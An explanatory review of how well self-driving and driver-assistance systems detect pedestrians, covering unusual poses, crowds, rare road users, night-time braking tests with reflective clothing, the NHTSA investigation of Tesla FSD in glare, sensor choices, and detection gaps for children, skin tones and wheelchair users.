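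Engineers can add wider presets, and many newer detectors don't use presets at all. But detectors still need examples of people lying in the road, and ordinary street recordings contain few, so researchers have searched for them or staged them. For *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017), researchers gathered 951 images by searching the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall". *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a dataset recorded in orchards, includes staged falls and mannequins lying between the trees. *PPD* (2023), a dataset made for automated parking, has separate groups for sitting, squatting and bending people, and another for people lying down, which the paper describes as the most dangerous cases.

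Test scores don't always show how well a detector recognises people who are sitting or lying down. The European street images include such people, but the benchmark leaves them out of its scoring, so a detector could miss every one of them and get the same score.

### Crowds

People in a crowd are hard to detect partly because they hide one another and partly because of how detectors remove duplicate boxes. A detector tends to produce several boxes for each person, so most designs include a step called non-maximum suppression. When two boxes overlap too much, this step keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other. Two people standing close together can also produce overlapping boxes, so the step can delete the box for one of them.

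For two boxes of equal height and width *w*, with one shifted sideways by *d*, the IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). If the limit is 0.5, the step deletes the second box whenever *d* is less than a third of *w*. If two people's boxes are each 60 cm wide, they must be offset by at least 20 cm, as seen from the car, for the step to keep both. Raising the limit keeps more boxes for people standing close together but also leaves more duplicates. At 0.5, the detector in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* deleted some neighbours' boxes and left some duplicates.

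Detectors in the DETR family learn to output one box per object, which removes the need for this step, but they still have difficulty with crowds. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) gives the best log-average miss rate on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded photographs, as 38.9%, achieved by a DETR detector designed for crowds. Missing one person in a group matters a great deal if that person steps off the kerb, though it may not matter if the car stops for the others.

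### People with bicycles, prams and wheelchairs

A woman pushing a pram can appear in lidar data as one cluster of points that looks like neither an adult nor a pram. Ma and colleagues note that even humans struggle to find prams in lidar scans. Their improved lidar detector scored about 9 for prams, and adding a strong camera detector raised the score to 45.

Cyclists are difficult for a similar reason, since they look much like pedestrians from some angles, but they need not be if the training data contain enough of them. In the European street images, pedestrians outnumbered riders ten to one, yet a detector trained on both found them about equally well. The people it missed included some leaning on bicycles, who, like the woman wheeling hers in Tempe, combined features of a pedestrian and a cyclist.

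Carrying something small doesn't seem to make a person harder to detect. The detectors in the 2025 pose study found people with bent elbows more easily, and bent elbows often mean that someone is holding a phone or a bag.

### Things that look like people

Clothes on display, pictures of people and reflections were among the main causes of false alarms in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*. Pictures and reflections made up a growing share of false alarms as the score threshold rose, because the detector gave them high scores. This is unsurprising, since a good photograph of a person contains nearly everything a camera detector uses to recognise people.

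Distance measurements and movement can expose some of these objects.

| Object | Do distance measurements help? | Does movement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | Yes, because it is flat | Sometimes, but a picture on a bus moves with the bus |
| Reflection in a window | Often, because it seems to lie behind the glass | Little, because it moves as the real person does |
| Mannequin or statue | Little, because it has a person's shape and size | Only over time, because people also stand still |
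| Large animal | Partly, through its size and shape | Partly, through its gait |

The review *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) suggests two further checks. A pedestrian's feet should be on the ground, which rules out a figure halfway up a billboard, and tracking can discard a reflection that appears in only one image. Mannequins pass both checks. Ignoring every person-shaped object that stays still would exclude them, but it would also exclude someone waiting at the kerb.

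Detectors that accept any typed word as a category also have a version of this problem. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested several on forest images with nobody in them. One, GLIP, reported about 21 people per image. For three others, between 63% and 79% of the false alarms were on belongings when "person" was the only word supplied. Adding words for the belongings substantially reduced the false alarms for several of the detectors, presumably because they then had a better label to use. Although these tests used forest images, a bag on a pavement could cause the same confusion.

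People can also design patterns that make a detector miss someone or report a person who isn't there.

### Why rare cases stay hard

Dangerous situations are rare in recordings of normal driving because road users try to avoid them. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and challenging scenes, including ones with pedestrians and cyclists. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, roughly 2,000 miles or 0.03% of the total.

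Recording more ordinary driving fills the gap slowly. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, each doubling of the training data improved detection by roughly the same amount. Choosing what to label works better. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) found that a lidar detector did much worse on the rarest 5% of pedestrians than on pedestrians in general, and that finding and labelling unusual examples improved the detector.

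In nuScenes, the most common kind of object has 1,670 times as many labelled examples as the rarest. The best system from Ma and colleagues, which the latest version of their paper compares with detectors from 2026, averaged 81 on common kinds and 29 on rare ones. It scored 89 for adults, 32 for children and 16 for police officers. A child whom the system labels "adult" counts as an error, so these scores don't show how often it fails to detect a person. When they replaced the camera detector's output with the annotators' own boxes and labels, the average for rare kinds rose from 29 to 74. The lidar detector must therefore have been detecting most of the rare objects already, and the main weakness was in recognising them from the images.

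A network can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar objects. A typical detector adds up the evidence for each label into a number *x* and converts it into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If *x* is 3, the score is 0.95. This calculation doesn't account for whether the network has been trained on anything similar. An unfamiliar object that shares a few strong features with cars can therefore get a high score for "car", and a person in a strange position can get a low score for every label because they share few features with the people marked in the training data. Ma and colleagues found that lidar detectors often mislabelled rare objects with high confidence.

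### Moving a detector to another city

A detector can lose much of its accuracy in a new place, because people, streets and cameras differ from those in its training data. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested this on 350 images they had collected and labelled in Lagos. A detector trained on KITTI scored 88 out of 100 on KITTI and 45 on the Lagos images. One trained on CityPersons, whose images come from many mostly German cities, scored 74 on the Lagos images, so Nigerian streets were not too difficult for a detector trained in Europe to do fairly well. The two training sets also differ in size, crowding, cameras and labelling, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

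*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* suggests that geography may account for the smaller part of the drop in performance on new datasets, at least within Europe. With season, weather, time of day and crowding matched, swapping training data between western and eastern central Europe raised the miss rate by only about 2 percentage points. By contrast, a detector trained on KITTI missed 58% of people on CityPersons, while one trained on CityPersons itself missed 17%. Further training on CityPersons brought the KITTI detector down to 17% too. A developer entering a new city can also train a detector further on local data, but has to collect and label that data first.

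### What vision-language models have changed

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images paired with text, including images of many things that driving datasets lack. Some researchers now use these models to build "open-vocabulary" detectors, which look for whatever a user names. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) used this approach to train a lidar detector. It scored 27.7 for cyclists at long range, which is still poor but much better than the 4.6 of an earlier open-vocabulary method.

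Training with language does not always beat conventional training, either. When Ma and colleagues used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, as the camera half of their system, it scored 26 on rare objects, while Co-DINO, a conventional detector, scored 29. Much of the progress on rare objects came from combining lidar with a strong camera detector and from training that detector on more images. Speed is another obstacle. The Co-DINO version took 0.36 seconds per scan on a powerful graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres, though the researchers had not optimised it for use in a car.

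The memory of a car's computer sets a tighter limit on general-purpose vision-language models, which can answer questions about a scene. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) calculated that a model with 78 billion parameters needs about 156 gigabytes of memory just to load, while a common computer for self-driving cars has at most 64. They therefore tested nine models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on simple questions, such as whether an image contained any people. The people or objects were 5 to 50 metres away. The best of these models was right about 60% of the time, and 23 human volunteers were right about 85% of the time. When asked which way a person in a real street was walking, the small models and the 78-billion-parameter model all did little better than guessing, while the humans were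 right 92% of the time. The small models were the leading ones of March 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Large models can already help without running in the car. Xu and colleagues used them alongside simple rules to search Waymo's logs for rare scenes. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) uses them for the same purpose, and describes a case in which a model correctly identified a wheelchair user in a traffic lane. Standard open-vocabulary detectors often label such a person a pedestrian or a cyclist. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But a search of stored recordings doesn't have to run in real time, and annotators can check the results before a smaller detector is trained on them.

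## How well do cars detect people in darkness, glare and reflective clothing?

Most of the detectors in those studies ran on recorded images. Insurers and motoring clubs instead test whole cars, usually by driving them down a closed track towards a dummy that crosses in front. They test automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the results apply to driver assistance and not to driverless cars. The tests also measure recognition and braking together, so when a car hits the dummy, testers outside the company can rarely tell whether its detector missed the dummy or its software braked too late.

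### Braking in the dark

More than 75% of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article about tests by the American motoring club AAA. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reports that pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

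At night a camera depends on light from street lamps or from the car itself. The light reaching a pedestrian from a headlamp is *E* = *I*/*d*² lux, where *I* is the lamp's intensity in the pedestrian's direction, in candelas, and *d* is the distance between them in metres. At 5,000 candelas, the pedestrian gets 12.5 lux at 20 metres but only about 3 lux at 40 metres, and black clothing reflects perhaps 4% of the light that reaches it. Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so the pedestrian's head and chest get less light than their shins.

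Faster cars need to detect pedestrians from farther away. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, 20 metres from 37 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, not counting any delay. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that most of the 2022 models that earned the institute's second-highest rating avoided a crossing dummy at 12 and 25 mph with their high beams on, but most struggled with low beams. None of them avoided the dummy in a 37 mph test with the dummy positioned along the road instead of crossing it.

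Newer cars do better at night. In tests AAA published in October 2025, four vehicles driven at 25 mph towards a robotic adult dummy avoided it 60% of the time in the dark, while the cars in its 2019 night tests never did. A track test of four vehicles can't show that automatic emergency braking is now significantly reducing night-time crashes, which is how AASHTO Journal interprets the result. The test speed was also fairly low compared with traffic on urban arterial roads, which often moves much faster than 25 mph. US pedestrian deaths have risen by over 80% in 15 years, and the increase has come on these roads after dark.

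### What the dummy wears

AAA also dressed its dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews use. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from helping the vehicle avoid the dummy to preventing detection entirely, depending on the vehicle.

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) describes an earlier, more detailed experiment for IIHS with three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph at night. The dummy wore all black, all white, black trousers with a reflective jacket, or the black outfit with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The light at the crossing, controlled with light towers, averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

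The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The table shows how much the cars, using low beams, had slowed on average by the time they reached the dummy.

| Clothing | Honda, no road lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no road lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
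| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

A 30% cut in speed leaves an impact at about 17 mph, with half the original energy. When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, high beams raised the Honda's average speed cut from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%. More road lighting usually helped, but the Honda did worse with the white outfit at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda slowed slightly less for that outfit as the light increased. Changes that make a person more visible to humans therefore don't reliably help a car detect them.

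The Subaru stopped in time in all but one run. That run used the reflective strips at 10 lux, and the car still slowed by more than 80% before the collision. The one collision was 2% of the Subaru's runs, so it made about 50. With so few runs, its true collision rate under these conditions could be as high as one in ten.

The Honda's results were surprising because it had earned the second-highest rating in IIHS's own night-time evaluation, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. A good score with one outfit is evidently a poor predictor of how well a car detects people in other clothing.

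In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC reported similar failures in a more varied group of cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC-Studie*). ADAC based its trials on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. All six cars stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest. When the dummy wore standardised reflective workwear instead, almost all of them reacted too late or not at all.

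Every car detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly every car failed to detect it when it wore reflective clothing and a school satchel. When the dummy wore reflective clothing and ran out from behind a parked car, only the Mercedes detected it.

ADAC set a separate reference speed for each car, so its results can't be used to rank the six. They are better evidence about the effect of clothing, because each car faced the same dummies in different outfits. *Stichprobe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, calls the study a spot check, and six models are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But the failures span several manufacturers and two continents, and AAA found at least one more case in its four vehicles, so it is unlikely that Honda and Mazda simply had an unusual fault.

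Reflective clothing is still worth wearing near ordinary traffic, and ADAC advises people to keep wearing it. As an invented example, suppose drivers overlook 10 in every 1,000 people in dark clothing who cross in front of them, and AEB fails to save 4 of those 10. If reflective strips cut the number overlooked to 2, then 2 people are hit instead of 4, even if AEB fails every time. The strips reduce the number of people hit whenever they help drivers more than they hinder AEB. A driverless car has no human driver to notice the strips, so its detector must cope with them by itself.

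### Why would a reflective strip hide someone?

Reflective strips on safety clothing are retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. A driver sits close to the headlamps, so the strips look very bright. Strips on the limbs and joints also trace the movement of a walking body, which people recognise quickly. A forward-facing camera records the same bright strips, but a detector that processes one image at a time can't use the movement.

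The trials show that the reflective strips themselves can cause the failure. Kidd and Spivey tested the dummy in the same black outfit with and without the strips. At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the plain outfit but didn't slow at all when the strips were added. IIHS says it doesn't know why the Honda and Mazda struggled. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware was inadequate or the detection algorithms couldn't handle how varied people look at night.

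Overexposure is the simplest possibility. For each lux of light, white cloth that reflects 80% has a brightness of about 0.25 candelas per square metre, and black cloth that reflects 4% has about 0.013. A reflective strip that returns 25 candelas per square metre for each lux, a modest figure for this kind of material, is about 100 times as bright as the white cloth and 2,000 times as bright as the black. A simple camera set to expose the strip correctly would record the rest of the body as almost black, and one set for the body would record the strip as a white smear. But many car cameras can record a brightness range far greater than 2,000 to 1, so overexposure is not inevitable.

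Brightness alone is also a poor explanation for the Mazda's results, because the car slowed more for the very bright reflective jacket than for black clothing at 0 and 10 lux. ADAC's cars likewise stopped for the ordinary vest but failed with the workwear. The position of the reflective material seems to matter as well as its brightness. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) reports that ADAC found reflectors set low on the body particularly disruptive.

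Low strips could harm detection more in at least two ways. If a headlamp is 0.7 metres above the road and its low beam dips by one centimetre per metre, then at 30 metres the top of the beam is only 0.4 metres high. Strips around the ankles would get the full beam, while a vest might be mostly above it. Strips on the legs could also disrupt the outline of the lower body, which mattered most for detection in the pose study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. Both explanations fit the trials, but neither has been tested directly.

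According to Hesse, ADAC suspects that the fault lies in the software that classifies road users. Bright bars on a dark background resemble marker posts, barriers and signs, and a network trained on few images of people in workwear could learn to treat such bars as roadside equipment. The software might then detect something in the road and still not brake for it. ADAC thinks updates could fix many of the cars already on sale. The Mercedes's success only weakly supports this idea, because both its sensors and its software differ from those of the other cars. A manufacturer could settle the matter by replaying the camera images from a failed run and checking whether the network produced no bounding box, a low score or the wrong label. If new software made the same car stop, the original sensors must have been good enough.

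### Glare and the Tesla investigation

Low sun reduces contrast because its light scatters in the windscreen and lens and adds brightness to the whole image. If a woman has a brightness of 100 units and the road behind her 200, the contrast between them is (200 − 100)/(200 + 100), or 0.33. Adding 1,000 units of scattered light to both reduces the contrast to 100/2,300, or 0.04. Dust, smoke and fog also scatter light, and they weaken the light coming from the woman.

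The IIHS, AAA and ADAC trials did not measure braking in glare. Much of the public evidence on glare comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone, after Tesla decided in 2021 to begin phasing out radar.

The US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD collisions in reduced visibility in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes. One of them, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian.

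The investigation concerns a separate function that is supposed to detect when the camera images have become too poor and alert the driver in time. It does not directly measure how often FSD misses people. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or mist, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, which was too late for the driver to stop. A driver at 65 mph who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 118 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the hazard.

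NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are indirect evidence about people, but people are probably no easier to detect in the same conditions, since cars are much larger and are among the most common objects in any driving dataset.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla, on an earnings call in April 2025, said a method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

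The photon-counting claim is partly plausible if it means that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. In the example above, the veil cuts contrast to about an eighth. But the random noise in a light measurement grows only with the square root of the amount of light, so the woman's difference from the background falls only to about a third relative to that noise. Raw readings could preserve some of this difference where ordinary image processing would discard it. They still can't remove the extra noise or recover anything from a part of the sensor that has reached its maximum reading, so "eliminates" is too strong.

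Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the count may be too low. NHTSA plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In October 2026, another pedestrian died when a Tesla hit them on a freeway in Vallejo, California. The driver said FSD was active, according to *Tesla erfasst Fußgänger auf kalifornischer Autobahn tödlich, laut Fahrer war FSD aktiv* (Dobler, 2026). A driver's statement is weak evidence of what the system was doing, and drivers have a reason to blame the car. Investigators would need the car's logs to establish whether FSD was on and, if so, whether it missed the person or detected them and failed to stop.

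### Are cameras enough?

Tesla believes a car can drive itself using only cameras and good software. People drive mainly by sight, and cameras record the most detail and are cheap enough to put on every car. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that additional sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must choose between them when their readings conflict.

The track tests give this view some support. The Subaru, which did much the best of the three cars in the IIHS trials, uses two forward-facing cameras for emergency braking and no forward radar. The Honda and Mazda each combine one camera with radar, yet both hit the dummy with reflective strips without slowing. The BYD and Hyundai in ADAC's trials also have radar, and both failed to detect the child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. Tesla has also done well in official ratings. Autotouring's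 *Euro NCAP the five safest cars of 2025* quotes a Euro NCAP official who put Tesla only a few points behind the Mercedes CLA, though these scores cover the whole car, including how well it protects its occupants.

Subaru's result is better evidence for a pair of cameras than for cameras in general. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference is *fB*/*z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *z* is the distance to the object. With *f* at 1,000 and cameras 35 centimetres apart, a person 20 metres away shifts by 17.5 pixels. The software can use this shift to detect that something is standing in the road even if it can't tell what it is. A one-pixel error in the shift changes the estimated distance by about 1.1 metres at 20 metres and 4.6 metres at 40. Nobody has shown that using two cameras is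 why the Subaru did so well, and its software also differs from the other cars'.

Radar didn't stop the cars from hitting the dummy, even though a strip that dazzles a camera should make little difference to radar. One possible reason is that radar has difficulty telling someone crossing the road from a stationary object. To avoid needless braking, engineers may therefore require the camera to confirm that a pedestrian is there. If the Honda and Mazda work this way, their radar can't make up for a camera that fails to recognise someone. This is a guess about two designs, but it shows that adding a sensor helps only if the software acts on its data.

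The case for more sensors is stronger in glare and on unlit roads. Radar and lidar do not depend on headlamps, and in Tempe both detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, although the software then mislabelled her. Other sensors can also reveal when a camera is performing poorly, which NHTSA suspects Tesla's warning function fails to do. If lidar or radar repeatedly finds a vehicle that the camera detector does not report, that disagreement, which Musk describes as a danger, is a reason for the software to slow down and warn the driver, even before it has worked out which sensor is right.

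Retroreflective material, like fog, can interfere with lidar. It can return so much laser light that the sensor records a halo of false points around it. The sensor would probably still detect an obstacle, but the halo might distort a person's outline. The IIHS, AAA and ADAC tests can't show how much lidar would have helped, because none of them compared the same car with and without it.

Thermal cameras work in darkness without headlamps because they record the heat radiation that objects emit, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. On a cold night a person stands out clearly against the road, and reflective strips don't send headlamp glare back to the camera at these wavelengths. The contrast shrinks when the road is close to skin temperature, as it can be on a hot evening. Ordinary glass blocks the radiation, so the camera can't sit behind a normal windscreen with the car's other cameras.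 Thermal images also have much less detail than ordinary ones, so thermal cameras are more useful as an addition to ordinary cameras than as a replacement.

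## Are some groups of people missed more often?

A detector can have a low miss rate overall and still miss most of the people in a small group. If children make up 1% of the people in a test, a detector that misses every one of them adds only about one percentage point to its overall miss rate. Researchers have therefore labelled people in street images by apparent age, sex or skin tone and scored detectors separately for each group. Detectors do worse on children in nearly every study. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than early publicity suggested, and there is very little evidence on wheelchair users.

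### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), an early and widely reported study, used BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. It included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller figures. The test images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

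Eight versions of two common detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. When a detection counted as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box (IoU) was at least 0.5, the more usual threshold, average precision was 92.0 out of 100 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. At a threshold of 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. If the software estimates distance from a box's height, a box only 0.7 times as tall as it should be makes someone 30 metres away appear to be 43 metres away. Lidar or a second camera can correct this error.

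In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people whom Wilson and colleagues had labelled in the BDD100K training images. On average, the detectors missed 31.1% of the light-skinned people and 38.6% of the dark-skinned people. King's College London reported this gap of 7.5 percentage points in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, and the press also covered it.

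Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of that gap. They missed dark-skinned people 31 and 28 points more often, while the average gap for the other six was 0.2 points. In the final version of the study, published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap for all eight was only 0.44 points. YOLOX missed 39% of dark-skinned people in the first version, but 5% or fewer at each of three levels of image contrast in the final one. Such a large change probably means something went wrong when the researchers first ran or scored those two detectors.

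Other work also gives little support for a large gap. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a detector on FACET, a collection of photographs labelled on a ten-step skin-tone scale. The detector did better on lighter-skinned people in the full collection. In images where everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. They then placed pedestrians in similar clothes in a driving simulator and found that skin tone made little difference. The simulator had only one suitable figure for each skin tone, so that result is weak evidence by itself.

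A cleaner test is to change only a person's skin colour. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) did this for software that recognises what people are doing. Several pairs of skin colours seemed to differ in how often the software changed its answer, but nearly all these differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, about one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance. According to the study, unrealistic images may have hidden a real bias.

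### Children and women

The evidence on children is more consistent. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) compared 33 detection methods, most of them older than today's neural networks. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, and the average miss rate for children was 1.3 times as high.

Li and colleagues found a larger difference in newer detectors. They labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults in images from Europe and the United States, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing hiding them. In the final version of the study, the eight detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults. The adult figures in the table come from a random 80% of the adults.

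| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5% | 27% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 26% |
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% |
| MGAN | 33% | 47% |
| ALFNet | 36% | 53% |
| CSP | 38% | 50% |
| PRNet | 44% | 61% |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower miss rates also tended to perform more equally across poses. The same pattern does not hold between children and adults here. The two best detectors overall missed children about five times as often as adults, while PRNet, the worst overall, missed them 1.4 times as often. A developer who lowers the overall miss rate can't assume that children benefit as much as adults.

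Differences between men and women are much smaller. In the 2023 version of the study, the detectors missed 20% of each by day, but 37% of men and 40% of women at night. In the final version, the detectors also missed women more often at night. Women's shorter average height alone is a poor explanation, because the 2023 results show no similar gap by day. Clothing might matter more in low light, but the researchers did not label it.

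### Rare, small or hard to see?

Detectors might miss some groups more often for several reasons, and each needs a different test. Children could be hard to detect because they are rare in training data or because they are small. A common suggestion is that low contrast at night explains any difference by skin tone.

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets to measure how often different groups appear. Children under 14 made up about 1% of the people labelled. People labelled as dark-skinned made up 12% and 18% in the two datasets with American images, and less in the others.

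To find out whether rarity matters, researchers have to change the training data or the way the network learns from it. Moussi, Ronval and Schiltz (2026) did this for face detection in *WIDER-FAIR* by leaving one ethnic group at a time out of the training images. Detection was already worse for Black people's faces, and leaving Black people out widened the disparities more than leaving out any other group. A group's share of the training data can therefore matter, but the effect may be smaller in street images, where clothes cover most of a pedestrian's skin.

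Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people during training. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

King's College London named uneven training data as a major cause of the gaps that Li and colleagues had found, but the study had not tested this. Li and colleagues did cut the number of adults in the test images, in steps, to 20% of the original, and detection was still much worse for children. This rules out the uneven test set as the source of the gap, but it doesn't show how adding more children to the training data would affect it.

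Size is a plausible explanation because children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. But children are also rare, so that pattern alone can't show whether size or rarity is the cause. A better test is to compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres and an adult 1.7 metres tall at 31 metres are both about 55 pixels high. If a detector misses both equally often, pixel height probably explains the gap. If it still misses the child more often, rarity or body shape must also play a part.

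The simulator results of Pathiraja and colleagues fit the size explanation. Their detector did worse on children overall, but the gap in its confidence scores disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, who fill more of the image. Even if size explains the whole gap, children are still at greater risk, because the car has less distance in which to stop for them (11 metres less in the example). Comparing children and adults at equal distance therefore matters most for safety, though comparing them at equal pixel height helps to find the cause.

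There is little evidence that low contrast causes a skin-tone gap. In the final version of Li and colleagues' study, the average gap stayed below one point at all three contrast levels, and its direction varied. Wilson and colleagues' detector did better on darker-skinned people at night, though the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people. Pathiraja and colleagues found no significant gap in dimly lit photographs but an advantage for lighter-skinned people in well-lit ones, the opposite of what the low-contrast explanation predicts. A more direct test would measure how much each person differs in brightness from the area just around them, because a person can blend into a dark wall even in an image with high overall contrast.

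### How small groups make a gap uncertain

Suppose a detector misses 5% of the 387 lighter-skinned people in the test images from Wilson and colleagues and 10% of the 100 darker-skinned people. The second miss rate is twice the first, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/387 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, runs from about −1 to 11 points. The result is compatible with no gap, and also with a miss rate three times as high for darker-skinned people. A study needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true miss rates of 5% and 10%, and about 8,100 in each group if the rates are 5% and 6%.

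Wilson and colleagues used a more cautious formula for their own scores. They calculated that a sample of 100 people gives a score accurate only to within 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They were somewhat reassured that many detectors showed the same pattern. But all those detectors were tested on the same 100 people, so if those people happened to be in difficult scenes, every detector would have scored worse.

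The result for children is much more certain. Their 44% miss rate, based on 591 children, is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, far less than the 20-point gap. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger if many of the children appeared in the same images.

The labels used to sort people into groups can also be wrong. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five annotators label the same people. When all five gave a definite label, at least one disagreed about light or dark skin for 35% of people, about sex for 5%, and about child or adult for 1%. Random labeling mistakes make a real gap between groups look smaller because they mix the groups. If 15% of the people in each labeled group actually belonged in the other, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.

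### Wheelchair users and people with other mobility aids

Wheelchair users made up less than 1% of the people in the six driving datasets. If the true share is 0.5%, a researcher looking for 430 wheelchair users would have to search through 86,000 people, nearly as many as Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in total.

Many datasets don't record mobility aids. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that adapt to pedestrians, found no labels for wheelchair users, children or elderly people in two widely used driving datasets, and identified only one public dataset with all three. *PMMA* (2026) presents a new outdoor dataset because its creators found none that showed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in real conditions and also supported tracking. Among older datasets, nuImages, a driving dataset, has a wheelchair label, and *Thermal Detection of People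 with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a set of more than 17,000 images. Those images come from indoor places such as hospitals, so they don't show street situations such as a wheelchair user coming out from between parked cars.

Because of this shortage, researchers have no good estimate of how often driving detectors miss wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out of their study because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from car cameras. In the nearest recent test, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) photographed wheelchairs so that automated vehicles could recognise the type and accommodate a boarding passenger. Networks trained on other images did well on clear photographs but worse on strongly blurred ones. Distance and movement also blur a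 wheelchair on the road, but a network that can't tell one type of chair from another may still detect the person sitting in it.

There are good reasons to expect self-driving cars to have some difficulty detecting people in wheelchairs. A person sitting in a wheelchair might be 1.3 metres tall, and so appear 33 pixels high at 40 metres, compared with 43 for a standing adult. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that the occupant or their belongings can hide the features that identify the chair.

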